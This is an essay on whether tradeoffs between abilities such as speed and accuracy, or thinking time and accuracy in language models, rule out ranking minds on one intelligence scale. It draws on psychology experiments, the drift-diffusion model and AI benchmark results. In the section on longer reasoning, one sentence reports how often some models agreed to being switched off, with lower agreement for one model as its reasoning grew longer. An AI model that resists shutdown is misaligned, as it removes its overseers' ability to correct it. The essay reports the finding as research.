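# Tradeoffs between cognitive abilities and the idea of a single intelligence scale

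## The claim that tradeoffs rule out a single scale of intelligence

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human, argue that nobody can rank minds on a single scale because a mind that gets better at one ability gets worse at another. Such a scale would give each mind one number, so that any two minds compare as higher, lower or equal. If the critics are right, the phrase "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Their argument relies on tradeoffs, in which, with resources held fixed, more of one desirable property means less of another. Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists find tradeoffs throughout thinking and learning. For example, a person who hurries through a test makes more mistakes, and a student who spends the evening on algebra has no time left for French.

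The ranking they attack is usually drawn as a line. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea widely known, drew it in a 2015 TED talk. According to Amara's transcript, AI starts at zero, reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and then a "village idiot". Moments later it is beyond the theoretical physicist Ed Witten. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a similar line in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that in everyday life the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On his longer line, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end.

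Drawing this line assumes that every mind has a place on it, so any two minds can be compared. It also assumes that the distances between minds are meaningful, so that the distance from mouse to village idiot can be called long and the distance from village idiot to Einstein short. Bostrom's forecast that AI will pass through the human range quickly relies on the second assumption.

### Kelly's and Davis's objections

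The technology writer Kevin Kelly published the best-known argument against a single scale in April 2017, in an essay called *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He lists five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman machines and answers them with five "heresies". The first is that intelligence has more than one dimension, which in his view makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He compares the single scale to the old ladder of being, which placed lower animals on the rungs below people. Biologists have dropped the ladder because every species alive today has an equally long record of successful reproduction, and he thinks students of intelligence should do the same. He points out that no scientist can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other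 ways.

These animals show that minds differ in their profiles. They don't show that the squirrel's memory *costs* it anything. That idea arrives with Kelly's second heresy, where he takes a maxim from engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension." A general-purpose mind, he argues, would be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none, and specialized minds would beat it at each of them. He offers no measurements for this. His case is that the maxim holds for everything else people build or nature grows, and that he sees no evidence of an exception for minds, though he grants that people haven't yet invented enough kinds of mind to know the full range. (The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rests his version of the argument on the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern how learning methods compare when averaged over all possible problems.)

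Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had made a narrower complaint in October 2014, in a review of Bostrom's book titled *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes differential equations for the growth of intelligence, which require intelligence to be a quantity with a well-defined value. Davis expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but replies that the argument depends on it, and that without it there is much less reason to expect a fast passage from human to superhuman intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes this last point. Some quantities, such as processing speed, brain size and memory size, behave as the equations require, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Davis accepts that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with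 a man and a mouse. He denies that this shows how long it will take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, partly because scientists know less about the rare processes that made Einstein exceptional than about the ones all people share.

Davis never mentions tradeoffs. His doubts are about whether intelligence is a measurable quantity at all, and they would stand even if every ability rose together. The tradeoff argument is Kelly's, though he doesn't lay it out in order. Assembled from his first two heresies, it runs:

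1. Abilities trade off, so a mind that gains in one loses in another.
2. Therefore no mind is best at everything.
3. Therefore nobody can order minds on one scale.
4. Therefore "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

### Ranking three minds on two abilities

A small example helps show where these steps might fail. Suppose three minds take tests in mathematics and conversation, each scored from 0 to 10. A scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in conversation, B scores 5 and 6, and C scores 4 and 2.

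One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every ability considered and better at one or more. A and B both dominate C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is better at mathematics and B at conversation. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking in which some pairs, such as A and B, can't be compared.

Combining these scores into a single scale requires someone to choose weights. If mathematics and conversation count equally, A ranks above B, with an average of 6 against 5.5. If mathematics gets a weight of 0.3 and conversation 0.7, B ranks above A, with 5.7 against 4.8. The order flips when the weight on mathematics falls below 3/7, or about 0.43. Units matter as much as weights, because doubling the points for conversation has the same effect as doubling its weight. A weighted average is also only one possible rule. Ranking minds by their weakest ability would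 put B first, with 5 against 3. C comes last under all of these rules, and would come last under any rule that gives some credit for each ability.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of achievable ability profiles in which no ability can rise without another falling. What is achievable depends on the *resource budget*: the time, energy, memory, data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a trained model) or computation that a mind can use. If A, B and C are the only profiles that a given budget allows, the frontier consists of A and B. C lies inside it because A scores higher on both abilities with the same budget. So tradeoffs constrain minds that already use their budget well, but an inefficient design can improve at everything at once.

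### What each step requires

The premise that abilities trade off has to hold for the abilities people care about, and for minds already on the frontier. Tradeoffs between some pairs of abilities in some minds aren't enough. Whether the premise holds is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

If the tradeoff holds everywhere, the claim that no mind is best at everything follows for minds with the same budget, and for all minds if there is some largest budget and the tradeoff still applies there. But a mind with a larger budget than A and B might score 10 and 7. It would still face a tradeoff, since its builders could perhaps have had 8 and 9 instead, but it would dominate A, B and C. A human brain and a data center don't run on the same budget, so the claim may well be true even if a machine could be better than human beings at everything they do. Kelly also sets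 a very high standard by comparing the generalist with the best specialist in each field, such as a chess program, which may beat a general-purpose AI at chess but also beats people.

The absence of a best mind doesn't by itself rule out a single scale. There is no largest whole number, yet any two whole numbers can be compared. One pair like A and B, neither of which dominates the other, is enough to prevent a complete ranking by dominance. Even then, a person can produce a scale by choosing weights, so the critic also has to show that no choice of weights is better founded than its rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) imagine someone who lists every type of cognitive task, gives each a weight, scores a system on all of them and combines the results into one figure. The figure might be 3.56 on one such model, while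 another model, about as plausible, would give a very different answer. They see no non-arbitrary way to divide up and weight all possible goals and environments.

That seems right for minds with crossing profiles, but it doesn't depend on tradeoffs. A and B might differ only because one studied mathematics and the other spent its time with others. The argument is weaker for pairs like A and C, where every reasonable choice of weights gives the same ranking. It is also weaker when people disagree about weights only within limits. For example, if everyone puts the weight on mathematics between 0.5 and 0.9, everyone ranks A above B.

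The last step, that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, needs the strongest premise. A partial order still ranks many pairs, and "smarter than C" is clear when said of A. For "smarter than humans" to apply to nothing, every possible machine would have to be worse than people at something. Kelly asserts this, writing that "no one entity will do all we do better", and argues for it by analogy. After 200 years of industry, machines taken together outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no one machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. His claim is a forecast, and it doesn't follow from tradeoffs or from the lack of a single scale. His fourth heresy, that every dimension of intelligence is finite, doesn't establish it either. He asks why human beings couldn't already be at the maximum, but a machine could tie with people at the maximum of one ability and beat them at the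 rest, and it would still dominate them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect humans to keep some advantages, such as manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes. They argue more specifically that AI systems face limits in data and optimization and have an architecture unlike the brain's. These are reasons to doubt that a dominating machine is near, but they don't make the idea of one incoherent.

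Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, is close to dominance: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* distinguishes three ideas of intelligence in his book: the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people perform, a measurable quantity along one dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. Kelly's objection applies to the measurable quantity, and so to the line and the growth curves, but not to Bostrom's definition.

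### Four properties that trade off

The premise that abilities trade off remains, and there the evidence is scattered across several sciences. The psychologist Marco Del Giudice and the biologist Bernard Crespi tried to collect it in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (2018). They describe any system with a function, natural or artificial, by four properties:

- **Performance** is the ability to produce the intended result.
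- **Efficiency** is the ability to do so with minimal use of resources, including time.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep performing despite noise, damage and other disturbances.
- **Flexibility** is the ability to keep performing over a broad range of inputs, including new ones.

Each property can conflict with each of the others. For example, one system for recognizing aircraft from pictures might match every picture to a fixed list of models, while another can add new models to its list. The second system is more flexible, but it has to decide whether an odd picture shows an unknown aircraft or a familiar one from a strange angle, and noise can mislead it. Conflicts also arise within a single property. A thermostat tuned to cancel slow changes in temperature overreacts to fast ones. For feedback controllers of this kind, each gain in stability against slow disturbances provably brings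 an equal loss against fast ones. Most of the tradeoffs on the map have no such proof.

Del Giudice and Crespi place several well-studied tradeoffs on the map themselves. The table adds others by analogy.

| Tradeoff | Properties in conflict | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy in human decisions | Efficiency and performance | Theirs |
| Thinking time and accuracy in language models | Efficiency and performance | By analogy |
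| Exploring new options and exploiting known ones | Efficiency and performance | Theirs |
| Bias and variance (a model too simple for its data, or one that fits the noise) | Performance and robustness | Theirs |
| Specialists and generalists | Flexibility against performance and efficiency | Theirs |
| One network trained on many tasks | Flexibility and performance | By analogy |
| Originality and reliability | Flexibility and robustness (loosely) | By analogy |
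| Savant skills and other abilities | Outside the map | By analogy |

Del Giudice and Crespi's framework doesn't cover savant skills because it describes one system with one function. When two mental systems do different jobs and compete for resources in the same brain, they have no shared standard of performance, and Del Giudice and Crespi acknowledge that their framework doesn't directly apply.

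Efficiency differs from the other properties in the table because it is equivalent to the resource budget. When efficiency conflicts with another property, a mind with more time or energy can often have more of that property. Del Giudice and Crespi make a similar point about other pairs, arguing that if performance and robustness both require energy, a system with more energy may be able to increase both.

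Several rows also describe a choice that one mind can make differently at different moments. Such a choice is a *setting*, like how long to deliberate. Adjusting it moves a mind along its frontier without moving the frontier. In many models of decision-making, a mind gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers, so raising the threshold makes the answers slower and more accurate. Foraging animals do something like this when they notice signs of a predator and search more slowly and carefully. Some settings are habits. Animals with "bold" personalities, for example, tend to decide faster and less accurately than others of their kind. A mind can also have two systems with different settings. Mammals have a fast, inaccurate circuit for reacting to predators and a slow, accurate one, but they also need a mechanism to choose between the two when they conflict.

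An ability, by contrast, depends on where the frontier lies. Suppose the two scores in the example measure speed and accuracy. A and B could then be the same person, hurried in the morning and careful in the afternoon, and we could not conclude from our failure to rank them whether two different minds can be ranked. A fair comparison would consider everything each mind can do. A second person who could score 10 for speed and 5 for accuracy when hurrying, or 7 and 8 when careful, would outdo the first at either pace, even though both trade speed for accuracy. Del Giudice and Crespi expect real groups to include people who process information so much faster than others that they can be more accurate even when they answer quickly, which can hide the tradeoff in comparisons between individuals.

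## Speed and accuracy in human decisions

People who hurry make more mistakes, and psychologists have studied this tradeoff for more than a century. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, dates the first demonstrations to 1899, in experiments on movement. In 1911 Henmon found the tradeoff in choices as well. He showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and sorted the answers by how long each had taken. Accuracy varied systematically with the time taken.

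The tradeoff also appears in other animals. Bumblebees that take longer to choose among artificial flowers tend to choose better, and they slow down when wrong choices give them a bitter drink. Ants looking for a new nest recruit others to a promising site, and the colony moves once enough ants have gathered there. A colony that has lost its nest moves after fewer ants have gathered, so it decides faster but less well. The evidence from rodents is mixed. In one experiment, rodents that took longer to tell smells apart were no more accurate, but mice that had to keep sniffing until a buzzer sounded did better when the buzzer came later.

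The widespread tradeoff between speed and accuracy seems to support Kelly's premise that a mind's gain in one ability comes with a loss in another, but whether it does depends on what changes when a person slows down.

### Judging the direction of moving dots

Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, measured speed and accuracy with a task common in vision research. An observer watches a circular patch of white dots on a dark screen. Some of the dots drift together left or right, and the rest jump to random positions. The observer decides which way the patch is moving and answers by looking at a target on that side. The dots vanish as soon as the eyes move, so the observer controls how much evidence to see. The experimenter controls the difficulty by changing the share of dots that move together. In a first experiment with six observers,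 accuracy was almost perfect when more than about 25% of the dots moved together. Answers were slowest when none did and observers could only guess.

In a second experiment, Palmer and Huk tested themselves. At the start of each session, they were told to aim for an average response time of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the hardest displays. Each man gave 120 answers at each of seven levels of difficulty under each instruction. They hit their target times, and they were more accurate when they took longer. The instructions mattered most when the motion was weak, and hardly changed response times when it was strong.

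Other experimenters had already established the tradeoff by several methods, so the evidence for it does not depend on two researchers testing themselves. Heitz describes a 1966 experiment in which Fitts used points to make people favor speed or accuracy. A fast correct answer always earned 1 point and a slow wrong answer always lost 1 point. When Fitts wanted speed, a slow correct answer lost 0.5 points and a fast wrong answer lost only 0.1. When he wanted accuracy, he swapped those two penalties. Response times and errors shifted even when nobody told the participants to hurry or to take care.

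On very easy tasks, such results can be explained by hurried people guessing more often. If every answer were either a blind guess or a careful decision, hurrying would only increase the share of guesses, and the careful decisions would be just as accurate. But when Swensson made the task harder and removed the answers that looked like guesses, accuracy still varied with time. Reed prevented quick guesses by making people wait for a signal before answering, and their accuracy still depended on how long they had waited. People who answer early seem to be using partial information.

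### The drift-diffusion model

The leading explanation is that people collect noisy evidence until they have enough of it. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analyze the simplest version, the *drift-diffusion model*, for choices between two options. Suppose that the dots are in fact moving right. The model has a running total of evidence, which starts at 0 and changes as follows:

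1. The total rises by A per unit of time on average. A is the *drift rate*, which is higher when the evidence is clearer or when the observer is better at extracting it.
2. Random noise of size c pushes the total up or down at every moment.
3. The observer answers "right" if the total reaches a threshold z, and "left" if it reaches −z.

Waiting improves accuracy because evidence builds up faster than noise. If nothing stopped the process, the total after time t would have an average of At and a standard deviation (a measure of its random spread) of c√t. If A and c are both 1, the average and standard deviation are both 1 after one unit of time. After four units, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is only 2, so the total is much less likely to be on the wrong side of zero.

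Two formulas give the results of this process:

- Error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))
- Mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

Here exp(y) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power y, and tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. Response time also includes a *residual time*, which covers seeing the dots and moving the eyes. The table shows the formulas' results when c is 1.

| Drift rate A | Threshold z | Errors | Mean decision time |
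|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

Doubling the threshold cuts errors from 11.9% to 1.8%, but decisions take about two and a half times as long. Doubling the drift rate cuts errors by the same amount, because the error rate depends only on A multiplied by z (when c is fixed), and it also makes decisions faster. In the terms of the previous section, the threshold is a setting and the drift rate is an ability. A person can trade time for accuracy by raising the threshold, but a higher drift rate can improve both speed and accuracy.

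The formulas imply that decision time at a given error rate is proportional to (c/A)². Someone with twice the drift rate therefore needs a quarter of the decision time to be equally accurate, as the last two rows show. Halving the noise would have the same effect.

Palmer and colleagues fitted a version of this model to their data and found that the instructions mainly changed the observers' threshold setting and had little effect on their ability. From the fastest instruction to the slowest, the threshold rose from about 0.5 to 1.3 in units of noise, while sensitivity, the drift rate per unit of motion strength, fell only from 28 to 25. These values imply that when 3.2% of the dots move together, a hurried observer makes errors about 29% of the time and a slow one about 11%.

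The separation isn't perfect, though. Heitz and Schall trained monkeys to search a display quickly or carefully on cue, and recorded from single neurons in the frontal eye field, a brain area that helps plan eye movements. When the monkeys had to be fast, these neurons fired more before each trial began and responded more strongly to what the monkeys saw. They were also more active at the moment of decision, although a lower threshold should have made them less active. So brains don't seem to speed up decisions simply by lowering the threshold.

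If stronger responses to the display carry more information, hurrying might raise the drift rate a little, which would fit the small fall in sensitivity when Palmer and Huk slowed down. Palmer and colleagues offer another explanation, that observers may combine evidence less effectively over longer periods. Sensitivity changed little compared with the threshold, which more than doubled.

### Choosing a threshold

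The best threshold in the model depends on the goal. One common goal is to give as many correct answers as possible per unit of time, and Bogacz and colleagues prove that this goal and several others each have a single best threshold.

The best threshold depends on the pace of the trials. If each correct answer earns one point, A and c are 1, and each trial takes one unit of time in addition to the decision, a threshold of 1 earns 0.50 points per unit of time and a threshold of 2 earns 0.34. If each trial takes 20 extra units instead, a threshold of 1 earns 0.042 and a threshold of 2 earns 0.045. When the wait between questions is long, a slower decision adds relatively little to the total time.

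Heitz reports that people become slower and more accurate, without being told to, when experimenters lengthen the pause between trials. However, some people don't adjust at all, and even the most responsive may need 20 trials to do so.

Both thresholds in this example belong to one person. Someone else with a drift rate of 2 and a threshold of 1 would earn 0.66 points per unit of time at the fast pace and 0.048 at the slow one. At each pace, that is more than the first person earns with either threshold.

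### Why no rule is faster at the same error rate

A rule that used the evidence better than a threshold does would make the tradeoff easier to avoid. Statisticians worked out the best rule during and after the Second World War.

Suppose a person draws cards from one of two decks and has to say which deck it is. In the first deck, two-thirds of the cards carry the letter P and one-third carry Q. In the second, the letters are equally common. If the decks are equally likely at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 1. Each P multiplies the odds in favor of the first deck by 4/3, and each Q multiplies them by 2/3. After P, P and Q, the odds are 32 to 27, which only slightly favors the first deck. In the *sequential probability ratio test*, the person draws cards until the odds in favor of one deck pass a limit chosen in advance, such as 9 to 1, and then names that deck. Heitz describes a 1958 experiment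 by Becker in which people drew lettered cards in much this way, and their choices agreed at least roughly with the test's predictions.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any rule with error rates at least as low as this test's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two alternatives is true. The drift-diffusion model is the limit of this test as the observations get smaller and more frequent until evidence arrives continuously. So for a given drift rate, noise and error rate, no rule has a shorter average decision time than this model.

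An observer who stops at an evidence threshold makes fewer errors than one who always looks for a fixed time and then picks the side with more evidence, if both take the same time on average. Bogacz and colleagues also give a formula for the fixed-time rule. When A and c are 1, a fixed time of 0.76 leads to about 19% errors, compared with 11.9% for a threshold observer who takes 0.76 on average. To match 11.9%, the fixed time would have to be about 1.39. The fixed-time observer does worse because they keep looking when the evidence is already clear and stop too soon when it isn't.

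The theorem thus sets the best possible tradeoff between speed and accuracy for a decision of this kind, but not every decision process achieves it. Bogacz and colleagues also examine a "race" model, which adds up the evidence for each option separately and answers as soon as one total is high enough. They find that it isn't optimal, so a mind that worked this way could gain speed without losing accuracy.

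The proof covers only average decision time, so a single decision can take longer than it would under another rule. It also assumes two exactly specified alternatives and independent observations. In an experiment where the strength of the motion changes unpredictably from trial to trial, the observer doesn't know how informative the evidence is, and a constant threshold may not be the best rule overall.

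### Comparing people on the same task

If people differed only in drift rate, noise and threshold, the model would allow a complete ranking of them on any one task, because of any two people, the one with the higher ratio of drift rate to noise could match the other's error rate in less time.

Residual time slightly complicates this result. Among the six observers in the first experiment by Palmer and colleagues, JD had a sensitivity of 28 and a residual time of 0.334 seconds, while EH had a sensitivity of only 9 but a shorter residual time of 0.298 seconds. On these figures, when 12.8% of the dots move together, EH would need about 0.87 seconds to be right 88% of the time, and JD about 0.39. When all the dots move together, the decision takes almost no time and EH would be about 0.03 seconds faster, so neither observer is faster at every level of difficulty. However, that margin is tiny,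 and Palmer and colleagues warn that their estimates of residual time depend heavily on the exact shape of the fitted curve. The data also give no evidence that EH's shorter residual time caused the low sensitivity.

Ordinary test scores don't separate a person's ability from the balance they strike between speed and accuracy. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy* (2020) argues that, in psychological measurement generally, every decision involves such a balance, whether or not the person chose it deliberately, so neither speed nor accuracy can be read directly as ability. An experimenter can get around the problem by testing the same people at several speeds and comparing their whole curves of accuracy against speed.

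Heitz and Engle compared people who had scored high or low on a test of working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over short periods. Participants saw strings of letters such as HHSHH and had to identify the middle one, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder strings, where the outer letters pointed to the wrong answer, both groups performed at about chance level when they answered fastest, and both reached the same accuracy with enough time. At intermediate speeds, the group with better working memory gained accuracy faster, so they were more accurate at most speeds and never less accurate.

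The same method can show whether a slow person is cautious or inefficient. According to Heitz, alcohol reduces the accuracy that people gain with extra time, and larger doses reduce it more. Older adults tend to set higher thresholds than younger people, sometimes higher than would earn them the most reward, but experiments that control the threshold find that they also process information less well. A single test of an older person's reaction time would not separate caution from decline.

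### Mental speed and intelligence

People who respond faster in simple laboratory tasks also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 50 years of research and averaged the correlations between measures of intelligence and mental speed across 172 studies with 53,542 participants. A tradeoff between speed and intelligence would produce the opposite pattern. The correlation reveals little about the cause, because response time depends on drift rate, threshold and residual time. If cautious people are no more or less intelligent than others, differences in caution add noise to response times, and intelligence will correlate less strongly with response time than with drift rate.

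Results on harder problems look different at first. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) found that people with higher intelligence scores took longer over difficult problems. A critic of the single scale might see this as a tradeoff, in which greater intelligence makes people better at hard problems but slower at them.

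The drift-diffusion model allows another interpretation. Suppose an abler person has a drift rate of 1.5 and a threshold of 2, and a less able person has a drift rate of 1 and a threshold of 1. With c at 1, the abler person takes 1.33 units of time on average and makes errors in 0.2% of decisions, while the less able person takes 0.76 units and makes errors in 11.9%. The abler person is slower only because of the higher threshold. If that threshold were lowered from 2 to 2/3, the abler person would also make errors in 11.9% of decisions but would take only 0.34 units, less than half as long as the less able person.

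This reading stretches the model, because choosing between two directions of motion takes about a second, while a hard reasoning problem can take many steps. People may also differ in when they give up, which would make some low scorers fast for reasons unrelated to evidence. To find out, researchers could give both groups the same hard problems under the same series of deadlines. If the higher scorers were still at least as accurate at every deadline, their slowness would be a choice. If they did worse under short deadlines, the two groups' accuracy curves would cross, and neither group would be more accurate at every deadline.

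## Thinking time and accuracy in language models

Language models can trade speed for accuracy, as observers do when they watch moving dots. A *reasoning model* can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and the more it writes, the longer the user waits. AI companies count this writing in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and charge for each one. *Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

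If more test-time compute makes answers more accurate, then machines also trade speed for accuracy. It matters for Kelly's premise whether a better model only strikes a different balance between the two or is more accurate at the same speed.

### How a model spends computation on an answer

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways to use extra computation on a question after training, including longer deliberation. For example, a model multiplying two large numbers can write down the partial products and add them instead of producing the result at once, and it can go back when a step looks wrong.

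Another way is to generate several answers and choose among them, for example by a vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 3 attempts is then right 65% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each attempt is usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 25% of the time.

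A reliable checker, such as a program that tests computer code, helps more than a vote among answers because one correct attempt is enough. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds in 20% of them would succeed at least once in 10 attempts 89% of the time. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Many companies let the user choose how much computation to spend through an *effort setting*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has six, from no reasoning to "max". Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists the same price for all six and output speeds between 104 and 122 tokens per second, so a higher setting produces more tokens at about the same speed. The setting acts like the threshold in the drift-diffusion model, because it changes how long the language model works on a question but not what it has learned.

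### The exchange rate between training and answering

Developers can also use the computation earlier, in training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the tradeoff between computation during training and computation during play in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, a trained network searches ahead through possible positions, and Jones varied the size of this search from 1 position to 512.

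On a 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. A network that had to search 300 positions per move could play as well with about 20 after ten times as much training, and with one or two after a hundred times as much. The tradeoff stops when the search is down to one position.

Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

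Developers pay to train a model once, but they pay to run it every time it answers. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) calculates that if extra training costs C and saves s per token at the same quality, it pays for itself after C/s tokens. With invented figures, $10 million of extra training that saves $2 per million tokens breaks even after 5 trillion tokens. Meta trained the smallest of its original Llama 3 models, which has about 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than would be best if training were the only cost.

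Recent work on how to split a budget between training and answering relies on simplified mathematical models. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) models a developer who divides a fixed budget between training examples and repeated attempts at each question. At the best split, spending slightly more on either would bring the same gain. Up to a point, training also makes repeated attempts more productive, and until then the developer should spend more on training than a simpler calculation would suggest.

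*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a model that generates several candidate answers and uses a second model as a judge to pick the best. Generating more candidates works better than more training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Nobody seems to have published a rate like Jones's for today's commercial language models.

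### Score and cost at different effort levels

ARC Prize, an organization that designs reasoning tests for AI, publishes scores together with costs. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses lines to connect each model's results at different levels of effort, and the lines typically flatten as thinking time grows. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model from late 2024 is an extreme example. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), it solved 76% of the visual puzzles in the first ARC test at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000, so spending a hundred times as much halved its errors.

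OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a very different curve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers six effort levels on the third ARC test, which consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize ran the test with two *harnesses* (software that connects a model to the games). The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The costs are for the whole test.

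| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, Astra's score rises and its cost falls as effort increases from medium to max. Max effort has the best score and the lowest cost of the six settings, so choosing it involves no tradeoff between the two. On the Provider Adapter harness, the Pareto frontier contains only high effort, with the best score, and max effort, with the lowest cost.

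This is probably because the model has to process the state of the game again at each of a game's many moves. A model that works out the rules early needs fewer moves, so more thinking per move can mean less computation per game. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many moves as people do. Similarly, in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the AI startup Poetiq says that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, is probably cheaper at extra-high effort than at high effort because it reaches correct answers sooner.

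Some of the tokens a model uses in such tests are due to the harness rather than the thinking the task requires. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high on ARC-AGI-3, with a sixth of the output tokens, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work things out again, so it scores lower and uses more tokens.

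Newer models can also be both cheaper and more accurate. On the second ARC test, The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano scored 2.5% for $0.03 per task and GPT-5 Mini 4.4% for $0.20, while xAI's Grok 4 scored about 16% for $2 to $4. Later that year, GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort beat Grok 4 on both score and cost, with 52.9% for $1.90 per task, according to the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

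Companies set their own prices, so part of such a price fall could be commercial, a problem that token counts avoid. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort and used fewer output tokens per task. Being more capable with fewer tokens is the equivalent of a higher drift rate in people.

The evidence from the third ARC test is less complete, but it covers every effort level. Even Astra's lowest score, 17.5%, is more than twice the 7.78% that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for GPT-5.6 two months earlier. By November 2026, the list showed GPT-6.2 at 100%, so extra effort could not raise its score.

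### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which models do worse when they reason longer. They tested nine models, including three versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek R1. In one set-up they asked for a certain amount of reasoning, and the models did reason longer when asked for more. In the other they left the length to the model, asked each question five times and compared the shortest responses with the longest.

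In the simplest questions, the researchers wrote a line such as "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code, and then asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2. The table shows some of the largest losses in accuracy.

| Irrelevant material | Model | Who set the length | Accuracy with short or no reasoning | Accuracy with long reasoning |
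|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Claude Opus 4 | Researchers | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Computer code | Claude Opus 4 | Researchers | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Probability, five statements | DeepSeek R1 | Model | 70% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4 tended to return to the irrelevant material even after considering the simple answer. OpenAI's o3 did not have this problem when the researchers set how long it reasoned. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy held steady on questions with probability statements and rose on questions with code, although it started lower.

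Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which were weaker predictors.

Longer reasoning also changed answers to questions without a correct answer. When asked whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with a lot. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%.

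Gema and colleagues built most of these tasks to expose particular weaknesses. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned longer. When the model sets the length of its response, a mistake could also be the cause of a longer response, because the model may write more while trying to recover. This fits the results on logic puzzles, where the longest responses often contained repeated attempts to resolve contradictions. Most models did worse in their longer responses to these puzzles, but Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini improved overall when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Drops in accuracy when researchers request more reasoning are therefore better evidence that thinking longer does harm than drops in responses whose length the model set.

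These losses look more like faults of training than something that must happen to every reasoner. A model that gets the fruit question right at once could, in principle, keep that answer however long it thought. One variant of the task suggests why models don't. When trivial questions were worded to resemble famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox, models often applied the complicated solution they had learned for the real puzzle. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate, apparently because they disguised the resemblance.

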